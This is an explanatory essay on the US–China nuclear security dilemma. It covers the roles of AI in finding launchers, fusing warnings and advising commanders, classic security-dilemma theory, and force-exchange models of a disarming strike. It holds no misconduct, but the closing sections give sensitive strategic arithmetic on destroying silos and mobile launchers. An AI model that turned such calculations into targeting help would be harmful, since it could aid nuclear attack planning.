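# The US–China Security Dilemma over AI and Nuclear Weapons

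## Nuclear retaliation, disarming strikes and the uses of AI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which both governments describe as a means of deterring attack. For most of the nuclear age, China's arsenal was small, and American planners gave it far less thought than the Soviet or Russian one. Over the past decade, China has enlarged its arsenal, and both militaries have started using artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns from data to recognise objects, combine sensor readings or suggest actions.

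Analysts often describe the result as a loop. American sensors get better at finding missiles, and American defences get better at stopping them. Chinese planners worry that a US attack could destroy most of their nuclear force on the ground and that US defences could intercept the rest. China then digs more missile silos and builds a warning network that would let it fire sooner. American officials see the silos, wonder what they are for, and ask for new weapons and defences, which worry Chinese planners further. Scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind.

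Parts of the security dilemma are visible in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that American advocates of nuclear weapons want more warheads on existing launchers in response to China's deployments. It also cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence system. In November 2026, The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Some of the military researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI, according to *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), La Nouvelle Tribune's French-language account of the review. These fears and forecasts do not establish that AI can already locate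 Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones.

Americans tend to see their missile defences as a response to threats in general, while Beijing sees them as aimed at China, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a paper from a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Cheng doubts that worry about American weapons is the only cause of China's build-up.

### Deterrence by retaliation

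A state that cannot stop incoming warheads can still deter an attack if the enemy expects a devastating reply. This requires second-strike capability, meaning that enough of the state's weapons would survive a nuclear attack to deliver that reply. When both sides have it, neither can escape the other's retaliation. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, known in the Cold War as mutually assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 test, under which the balance is stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first.

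Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate effectively is a disarming strike. Such a strike does not have to destroy every weapon, because missile defences can try to stop those that survive. This is why Chinese planners worry about American sensors and interceptors together.

Suppose a country has 200 warheads that can reach its enemy. An attack that destroys 90 per cent of them leaves 20, and defences that stop half of those let 10 through. If better sensors raise the share destroyed to 95 per cent, only 5 get through, so a gain of five percentage points halves the retaliation. With 600 warheads, the same country could still get 15 through at the higher rate, which makes building more an obvious response. The difference between 5 and 15 matters little if the attacker's leader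 is unwilling to lose even one city. But military planners are expected to be pessimistic about their own side's prospects, so they may not rely on an enemy being that cautious.

### How each kind of weapon survives

A silo is a hardened vertical tube in the ground, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Because an enemy knows exactly where it is, a silo missile can survive only if the silo withstands the blast, if there are more silos than the attacker has warheads to spare, or if the missile launches before the attack lands. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the silos in two of China's new fields stand roughly three kilometres apart and that the fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. That spacing forces an attacker to aim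 at each silo separately.

Missiles that carry several warheads are more tempting targets, because an attacker who uses one or two warheads against a missile carrying three may destroy all three. The United States has cut its Minuteman III silo missiles from three warheads to one each, partly to meet treaty limits and partly because officials consider single-warhead missiles more stabilising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on strategic forces.

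Road-mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry and fire missiles. They are much easier to destroy than silos, and a blast some distance away can wreck one, so they rely on moving to avoid being found. China also keeps launchers in tunnels spread across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. That judgement depends on how hard the launchers are to find, so better search tools could weaken it.

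Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find, though in port they are as exposed as any ship. They must also get within range of their targets. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. From waters near China, a missile with that range can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States, although the Pentagon believes China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3.

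Bombers are easy targets on an airfield, but given warning, crews can get them into the air within minutes. Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn back, although it needs hours to reach its target and has to get past air defences.

### How many warheads each side has

The newest comparable figures are for January 2026 and come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

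| | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

"Deployed" covers warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the "military stockpile" adds usable warheads in storage. The July 2026 FAS estimate for China is also about 620, but Kristensen and Korda contributed to both estimates, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. China has never published a total, and FAS can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assuming that up to 160 warheads belong to the new silos.

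The United States has about 1,370 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles. Its 400 silo missiles carry one each, so roughly 970 must be on submarines, where they are hardest for an attacker to reach. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the present American stockpile.

### From launch to impact

A missile from China would take about as long to reach the United States as one from Russia, the case American planners have studied most closely. The flight lasts around 30 minutes, or perhaps half that for a missile fired from a submarine closer to the coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on nuclear command and control. The defender has only that long to act before impact.

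Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that an infrared satellite would detect a rocket's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. The engines burn for only four to seven minutes, and afterwards ground radars have to find the approaching warheads. Officers must then assess whether the attack is real. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, they treat it as real only if two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, confirm it.

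In the United States, the president alone then makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service says the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the time for weighing the options at two to three minutes at best. The figures probably differ because the longer one includes the briefing. A 1975 RAND report, among the declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that a Minuteman missile would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. On those figures, an order given after about the 23rd minute may come too late to launch the silo-based missiles before they are hit.

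China's leaders face similar time pressure. The Pentagon wrote in 2025 that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda infer that China is building a system much like the American and Russian ones, with radars to check the satellite warnings.

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The US government prefers the term "launch under attack". The idea goes back at least to 1959, when the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that early detection would let American missiles leave "before they are destroyed", according to documents at the National Security Archive. Launching on warning saves vulnerable silo missiles, which also makes attacking them pointless. But a false alarm could start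 a nuclear war, because nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The alternative to launching under attack is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing it, establishing what happened, and replying with the forces that remain. US policy keeps both options open, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, since enough American forces would survive. Some reformers want a president to choose retaliation during the attack but delay carrying it out until a set time. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this.

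Submarines let a country wait before firing its nuclear weapons because they are likely to survive a first strike. A country that might have few weapons left after such a strike has more reason to fire early and to fear that its enemy knows this.

### China's older practice

Mao Zedong wanted the bomb to prevent what Chinese leaders called nuclear blackmail, and regarded it as a weapon of great psychological power but little use in fighting. Cheng writes that Mao's successors thought a "lean and effective" arsenal was enough. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no first use. However, Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said in private that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if China's nuclear forces come under conventional attack.

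In line with its policy, China kept its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. Most warheads were held in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis, the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, would raise the alert in stages. Analysts count six, from everyday readiness to the formal launch order. Crews would fit warheads to missiles at some point before launch.

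This arrangement makes an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely. Its defenders argue that it is also a deterrent, because an attack would almost certainly follow a period of tension long enough to get the warheads out, and no attacker could be sure of finding every launcher. Both arguments depend on time and concealment, so an attacker who struck the depots early, or who could follow the launchers as they left their tunnels, would undercut them.

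China still keeps most of its warheads in storage. SIPRI estimates that about 34 are deployed, but it relies partly on private remarks by American officials and acknowledges considerable uncertainty. The Pentagon nonetheless believes that China is moving towards what Chinese writers call an early-warning counterstrike (预警反击), which it equates with launch on warning.

### Four uses of AI

Computers have helped to run nuclear forces for decades. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older automation, which follows if-then rules written by people, from deep learning, which extracts patterns from data. Rule-based systems are dependable in predictable settings but perform poorly in novel ones. Deep learning is more powerful, but an adversary can fool it with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged it too immature for high-risk tasks without human control.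 Both kinds of system are called AI, and their effect on nuclear stability depends a good deal on the task they are used for.

The use of AI that worries Chinese planners most directly is finding targets. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because an enemy has trouble finding them and tracking them until a weapon arrives. Machine learning could help analysts search satellite images, radar returns and other data for signs of a launcher. Horowitz and colleagues accept this in principle but stress how difficult a disarming strike would be in real time. An attacker would need to know the current positions of nearly all the launchers at once, and those positions would have to stay accurate until the weapons landed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss whether AI could one day make the oceans transparent, exposing submarines.

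AI can also fuse warning data from satellites and radars into a single judgement about whether an attack is under way. This is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and people through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Faster and better fusion could give a leader more time to think and could catch a false alarm. Dumbacher says good data to train such a system is hard to produce, and nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

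A further step would be to use software to advise commanders by summarising a crisis, predicting the enemy's next move or ranking the available responses. Horowitz and colleagues emphasise the danger of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgement, and the short decision time described above would encourage it. The same software might also point out options that a tired staff had missed.

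AI can also guide weapons and defences. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey of official, technical and industry sources, lists precision guidance and manoeuvring as uses of AI in China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the glide vehicles steer through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Better guidance helps warheads evade interceptors, but it also helps interceptors hit warheads. According to *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, the risk of a given use depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, what role is left to humans, and whether the AI becomes a single point of failure.

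No public evidence shows that either state has given AI the decision to launch. American policy forbids it, and in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must keep that decision. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear forces mainly does supporting work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. This is an assumption because every nuclear state is secretive about its command system. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

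A rule about who orders a launch does not cover intelligence analysis, which includes the search for missile launchers. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology made a related point about the defender's side, telling The New York Times that nobody is entrusting launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to fire.

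## The theory of the security dilemma

The idea that a state's precautions can provoke the danger it fears is much older than the atomic age, but its modern form dates from when the political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz started from the fact that no authority stands above states. Groups living side by side without such an authority have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so each gathers power to protect itself. That power makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". This can happen even if no group wants a war or covets what its neighbours own.

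The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear age, he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. If he were right, governments could do little but accept the dilemma.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states are not at war all the time. He contrasted states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and threaten Germany's trade and colonies. British leaders often overlooked this threat, although they recognized the one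 from the German fleet.

### Trust and the cost of misplacing it

Jervis explained the security dilemma with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but will still leave if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to arm. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while the other arms. The numbers are invented, but they rank the outcomes as in the stag hunt. With these values, a government should expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

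Let p be the probability, as one government judges it, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as arming only if 4p is at least p + 2, that is, if p is at least 2/3.

If better sensors and more accurate missiles make a disarming strike thinkable, a government that holds back while its rival arms might lose its ability to retaliate. The value of that outcome then falls from 0 to −4. The expected value of holding back becomes 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, which matches or exceeds that of arming only if p is at least 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A government that was 80 per cent sure its rival would hold back would have held back before but will now arm, although neither side has become more aggressive. If both governments reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if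 both had held back, and each can cite the other's weapons as proof that it was right to arm.

Jervis thought this fear of being caught out was the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable state has to react to the first ambiguous sign. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. In the example, a government whose deterrent could survive a surprise might value being caught out at 1.5, and would then hold back if it saw just one chance in three that its rival would do the same. Jervis acknowledged that a less vulnerable rival is also harder to coerce and may use its safety as a shield for hostile acts.

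### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that two variables determine how much one state's efforts to make itself safer reduce another's security: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

Whether offence or defence has the advantage affects how far an arms race goes. Suppose one side spends a dollar on additional forces and its rival can restore its own safety for 50 cents. If the first side then responds with 25 cents, and each later reply is also half the size of the last, total spending stays below two dollars. If each reply must instead be 20 per cent larger than the one before, spending grows without limit. Jervis made the same argument without figures. The first case illustrates what analysts call arms-race stability, in which states have little incentive to build more weapons.

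The advantage also matters in a crisis, because a government that expects war has a reason to start it if it would gain by striking first. Crisis stability means that this incentive is weak. In 1914 European leaders believed that attack had a great advantage, and each army feared that the other would mobilise first. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Because leaders act on what they believe about a technology, a false belief that a weapon is decisive can do much the same harm as a weapon that really is decisive.

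When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they can protect themselves without threatening others. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that the distinction existed, arguing that a weapon's character depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed that many weapons are ambiguous but held that some, such as fixed fortifications, are almost purely defensive.

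Jervis argues that nuclear weapons reverse the usual categories of offence and defence. A secure second-strike capability works like a strong defence, even though it cannot stop an attack. It costs less than the enemy must spend to overcome it, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by striking first. Weapons that threaten only cities count as defensive, because a state could credibly use them only in retaliation. Systems that could destroy the enemy's missiles or protect a state's own population from them count as offensive.

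Jervis combined the two variables into four situations and gave a nuclear version of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Retaliation is secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. This is doubly dangerous. | Both sides rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy. The dilemma persists, but both can feel fairly safe. |
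| **Observers can tell them apart** | Both sides rely on submarines, but hunting submarines has become easy. Attack is possible, though preparing for it gives warning. | Both sides rely on submarines that cannot be found. This is doubly stable. |

Jervis warned that the most dangerous situation could return if both sides relied on land-based missiles with several warheads each. The United States and China do not fit neatly into any one of his categories. Most American ballistic missile warheads are at sea, while China depends more on land-based launchers, so better ways of finding them would hurt China more.

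### What arming tells a rival

Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, made his main addition to the theory in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He argued that a rival reacts to new weapons and also draws conclusions from them about the state that built them. Glaser distinguished states that seek only security from "greedy" ones, which would expand even if they were safe. Governments cannot observe each other's motives, so they treat a build-up as evidence of those motives.

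Glaser thought Jervis had not fully explained how rational states could come to fear each other more. Uncertainty alone does not explain this, because a government that learns nothing new has no reason to think worse of its rival. An arms build-up gives it a reason only if a greedy state is more likely to build up than a fearful one.

Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 30 per cent. It believes a greedy state would arm 90 per cent of the time and a fearful one 50 per cent. If the rival arms, the government's estimate of the chance that it is greedy rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.35), or about 44 per cent. If the government expects restraint only from a fearful rival, its trust falls from 70 per cent to 56 per cent. This is below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example, so the government arms too.

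The conclusion changes if the government understands that it can frighten its rival. If it thinks that a fearful state in its rival's position would also arm 90 per cent of the time, the build-up gives it no evidence either way and its estimate stays at 30 per cent. Governments find it hard to accept that they can frighten others. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet alarm at the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression.

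Similar reasoning can also be correct. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it could want more weapons. Chamberlain's suspicion was justified. The two cases differ in whether the arming state really was secure beforehand, which outsiders can easily misjudge.

### The fear of a surprise attack

The arms race unfolds over years, but a version of the same problem can arise within minutes. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may want the burglar simply to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

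Schelling asked whether such fears could feed on each other between two people who reason carefully. His model is easiest to follow with the numbers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a reissue of the 1960 book that includes the paper. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. There is also some chance, q, that the other side will attack through madness or accident.

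Waiting is worth (1 − q) − 0.5q, and striking is worth 0.5(1 − q). Waiting is better as long as q, the risk of an irrational attack, is below 50 per cent. If surprise attacks became more effective, so that a successful one was worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the limit would fall to 10 per cent. A side facing a 20 per cent risk would wait in the first case but strike in the second.

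In this model, fear does not build up gradually. If both sides know the risks and calculate correctly, either the danger of an irrational attack is too small to justify striking first, or it is large enough that attack becomes certain. Worrying about what the other side thinks one is thinking does not add to the danger. Schelling found that gradual escalation needs something else, such as nervousness, which makes each person more likely to shoot as he becomes more frightened.

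Officers can set a warning system to react to weak evidence, which raises the chance of a false alarm, or to wait for strong evidence, which raises the chance of missing a real attack. The more a government fears attack, the more false alarms it will accept. If a false alarm can trigger a missile launch, the government's rival is in greater danger and has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both sides then face a higher risk of accidental war than if they had agreed to wait for stronger evidence.

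Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because an inspector could examine the radars but could not see the important part, which is how much evidence officers would demand and how long they would wait. Schelling suggested that each side might instead make its own forces visibly less capable of a surprise attack, or that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

### Warning, tracking and missile defence

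Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive, since detecting an attack does not make it easier to launch one. Schelling's model shows why this depends on how a state responds to a warning. If China used an alert to disperse its launchers and protect its leaders, the United States would lose nothing. If China used the alert to launch at once, a false alarm could lead it to attack the United States. The satellites and radars could look the same in both cases, and they could also supply tracking data to missile-defence interceptors.

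Schelling pointed out that some improvements to a warning system could leave both sides with more false alarms, because a government may use them to make its system more sensitive instead of safer.

Sensors that track missile launchers or submarines are closer to offensive weapons, since an attacker needs them for a disarming strike. Jervis thought that a state could show it was content with the existing order by not developing the means to hunt its rival's missile submarines. But he saw this as difficult, because a navy has to study submarine-hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe, and it also needs to find attack submarines that threaten its shipping.

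In a conventional war, American forces would want to find the land-based Chinese missile launchers that threaten their bases and ships. These include launchers for the DF-26, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a search tool built to find conventional launchers might also find nuclear ones. Strategists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement.

Jervis treated the missile defence of cities as offensive because it could free a state to attack without fear of retaliation. Interceptors around missile silos have the opposite effect because they help a deterrent survive an attack. This distinction worked best when defences had a short range and a fixed location. A system that covers a whole country protects both cities and silos, so China has reason to worry about a US system of this kind even if the United States builds it to stop a few missiles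 from a small nuclear state.

In each of these cases, other states cannot determine the hardware's purpose from the hardware alone, and its owner can easily give false assurances. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear weapons and technology, applied the point to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, arguing that a state's efforts to help its own nuclear forces survive could easily look like a threat to another's ability to retaliate.

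### What software changes

Jervis's more hopeful situations depend on states being able to see what their rivals are building. He assumed that a state could rarely disguise the purchase of offensive weapons and would need considerable time to deploy them. Software weakens both assumptions. A new model for recognising launchers in satellite images might run on existing computers and use images that a government already collects. A foreign intelligence agency could count the satellites and still not know whether the model finds 10% or 90% of the launchers.

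A model's performance could also change quickly. It might improve after engineers train it on new images, or fail when the other side changes its camouflage, so an inspection would show only how it performed that day. The owner could reassure a rival by revealing the model's weaknesses, but the rival could then exploit them.

The uncertainty therefore has no obvious remedy, and it encourages planners to assume the worst, because underestimating a rival's model might lose their country its deterrent, while overestimating it wastes money. Yet software cannot find a launcher without sensors or destroy it without weapons, and these still take years to build and are often visible. AI makes the last step in a capability harder to see, but it does not hide the whole capability.

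Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects early hype to make people overrate a new AI system. As the technology improves, they may instead trust it less than it deserves. He applies this mainly to the militaries that use AI, but their rivals can misjudge the systems too. A Chinese planner who believed exaggerated accounts of American AI would have the same reason to build more missiles as one facing a system that worked.

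Glaser's argument about motives suggests that governments should look for actions that only a peaceful state would take. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, found that states can show peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if others can tell attack from defence and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, even greedy states buy defensive weapons, so a state has to make large concessions to prove its motives are peaceful. AI makes attack and defence harder to tell apart, so safe reassurance becomes even more difficult.

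### Does secure retaliation end the dilemma?

Many scholars doubt that two nuclear powers should face a security dilemma. If both have a secure second-strike capability, neither becomes less safe when the other adds weapons, so each can ignore the additions. This is the "nuclear revolution" view, a phrase Jervis used in the title of a 1989 book. He had already made the core argument in his 1978 article, where he wrote that a state can offset its rival's spending on a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own forces.

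On this view, the −4 in the trust example is a mistake. A country with secure retaliation loses little by holding back while its rival arms, so it needs little trust to hold back. China could answer better American sensors by building a modest number of additional mobile launchers, decoys or submarines, and the race would stop there. If it continued, the cause would have to be something else, such as prestige or pressure from military services and weapons makers.

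Critics reply that a state must work to make its retaliatory forces secure and can lose that security. Schelling made this point about American bombers, noting that 200 safe from attack were worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. He cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had recently argued that the nuclear balance was delicate. Jervis also conceded that instability would return if states could hunt submarines effectively.

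More recent critics, including the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argue that greater accuracy and better sensors have made nuclear forces easier to destroy. Automation could add to doubts about whether these forces would survive an attack, even if it doesn't work well. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought automation was less likely to improve a state's ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces than to make other states believe it had.

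Another reply is that, as Jervis observed, people strongly want more protection than an enemy's fear of retaliation can give them. A government that knows it would never attack may also find it hard to believe that its defences frighten anyone. Jervis added that leaders may treat warhead numbers as a measure of resolve, or plan for limited nuclear strikes in which a larger arsenal might help. Either belief would keep a race going between countries that could both retaliate. He thought American officials could weaken these beliefs by consistently calling them nonsense, because much of the world took its ideas about the nuclear balance from the American debate.

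The disagreement therefore depends partly on facts about weapons and partly on what leaders believe about them. Horowitz thinks states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second-strike forces. Johnson similarly expects less confident states, including China, to be more inclined to automate. Both predictions come from theory, and Horowitz says the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is still at an early stage.

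### Fearful and ambitious states

This reasoning assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. But one side might value arming alone at 5 rather than 3, because superiority would let it take something it wants. Arming would then be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any value of p. That government would arm even if it were certain that the other side would not. If both sides have these preferences, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to take advantage of the other as well as a reason to fear it. Jervis noted that cooperation may still be possible if the two sides expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

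The political scientist Randall Schweller went further, arguing in 1996 that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, because its neighbours are right to fear it. Glaser disagreed, partly because a greedy state may want territory and also fear for its survival, in which case threats could make it more dangerous. States are also usually unsure whether a neighbour is greedy, and that uncertainty is enough to set off a spiral between states that want only safety.

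Whether a state is driven by fear or ambition matters because each calls for a different policy. In *Fear Factor*, an essay on how to recognise a security dilemma, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard response to a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and communicating resolve. If the United States does this to a frightened China, it confirms China's fear. Reassuring an ambitious China is also dangerous. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders understood the security dilemma well but mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

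A build-up by a fearful state is not necessarily a mistake either. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser asks whether arming is the best way for a state to protect itself, given its circumstances. It may be the best way for a country whose retaliatory force really is vulnerable, even if a rival arms in response. Arming is a mistake when restraint or negotiation would have left the country safer.

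China's arsenal is only limited evidence of whether the country is fearful, ambitious or both. Either motive would lead it to want missiles that can survive an American attack. A fearful China would have less reason than an ambitious one to keep building once it was sure it could retaliate, but outsiders do not know how many missiles Chinese leaders think that takes.

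## Calculations of whether a disarming strike on China could work

Analysts use force-exchange models to help judge whether China could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. They start with the number of weapons on each side and multiply by the probability that each step of the attack succeeds. Governments keep most of those probabilities secret, so outside analysts must guess them. Their models are therefore better at showing which assumptions matter than at predicting the outcome of a war.

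### How the models count survivors

For each type of weapon, an analyst needs the number the defender has (N), the chance that the attacker locates each one (L), and the chance that the attacker destroys a weapon it has located (K). The expected number of survivors is the sum, over every type of weapon, of:

N × (1 − L × K)

Satellites can photograph silos, so L is close to 1 for silos and the result depends on K. For mobile launchers and submarines, the result depends mostly on L.

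Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and K, the probability of destroying a launcher once it is located, is 0.9. If the attacker locates half of them, 55 survive on average. If a better search raises the share to 90 per cent, 19 survive. China's force is about this size. It had 124 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), the previous year's edition of the FAS estimate.

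Missile defence then reduces the number of warheads that arrive. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) assumes that 80 per cent of the surviving missiles would launch properly and that each American interceptor would have a 30 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles. If 55 launchers survived, 44 single-warhead missiles would take off, and if the United States fired one interceptor at each, about 31 warheads would get through. If 19 launchers survived, about 15 missiles would take off, the United States could fire two interceptors at each, and about 7 warheads would get through. The better search cuts survivors by two-thirds and arriving warheads by three-quarters.

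Even so, the attacker would almost never destroy the whole force. With an 81 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.81^100, or less than one in a billion. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one.

That calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but many launchers may survive or be destroyed for the same reason. Suppose all 100 are parked in ten garrisons and the attacker sends two warheads to each. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything at its garrison, the chance of destroying the entire force is about 90 per cent.

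Shared failures can also save the defender. Suppose the attacker relies on one piece of recognition software that has a 90 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of finding none, perhaps because the defender has changed its camouflage. The average number of survivors is still 19, but there is now a 10 per cent chance that the whole force survives. If all the weapons also worked or failed together, the attacker would destroy everything 81 per cent of the time and nothing 19 per cent of the time. The chance of complete success can therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 81 per cent with the same average number of survivors. An attacker would find it hard to learn in peacetime how closely its failures are linked.

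### Silos

The attacker's odds have improved most against silos. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the two main ways states protect nuclear forces, hardening and hiding them. They used geospatial analysis and unclassified models, and summarise the results in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the figure now at about 90 per cent, because missile guidance has improved and submarine navigation is more precise.

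They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 hardened silos. With two warheads aimed at each silo, about 166 would have survived at the 1985 odds, and about two would survive at the present odds. Against the 350 or so silos China has added, the same tactic would take 700 warheads, about half of those the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles, and would leave three or four silos standing on average. The second warhead helps this much only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first, such as a mistaken estimate of how hard the silo is.

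Glaser and Fetter reached a similar conclusion about the roughly 20 silos that China had in 2016. They estimated that 40 Minuteman missiles, two for each silo, would have a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all the silos. If American commanders could detect failed missiles and quickly launch replacements, the chance would be at least 90 per cent. Reported decoy silos did not change these estimates much, since the United States could probably identify them or use extra warheads against them.

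These calculations assume that China does not launch its missiles on warning.

### Hitting a launcher that moves

The most detailed public calculation about China's mobile launchers is in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), by Li Bin of Tsinghua University. Li used photographs of the DF-31, then China's new road-mobile missile, to estimate that a loaded launcher weighs 55.7 tonnes, close to the limit of about 56 tonnes for that class of vehicle on Chinese roads. Li inferred that China may have given up some range and explosive power so that the launcher could use ordinary roads.

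Li then supposed that the United States knows where a launcher is and fires from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The warheads arrive 14 minutes later. By then, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be on any road within about 9 kilometres of its starting point. At China's average road density, that area contains about 45 kilometres of road. One 100-kiloton warhead would wreck a launcher anywhere along a 5.75-kilometre stretch, so the attacker would need about eight warheads to cover all the roads, or 16 if the road network were very dense.

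| Speed of launcher | Warheads needed per launcher | For the 20 launchers Li assumed | For 124 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 to 4 | 40 to 80 | 248 to 496 |
| 40 km/h | 8 to 16 | 160 to 320 | 992 to 1,984 |
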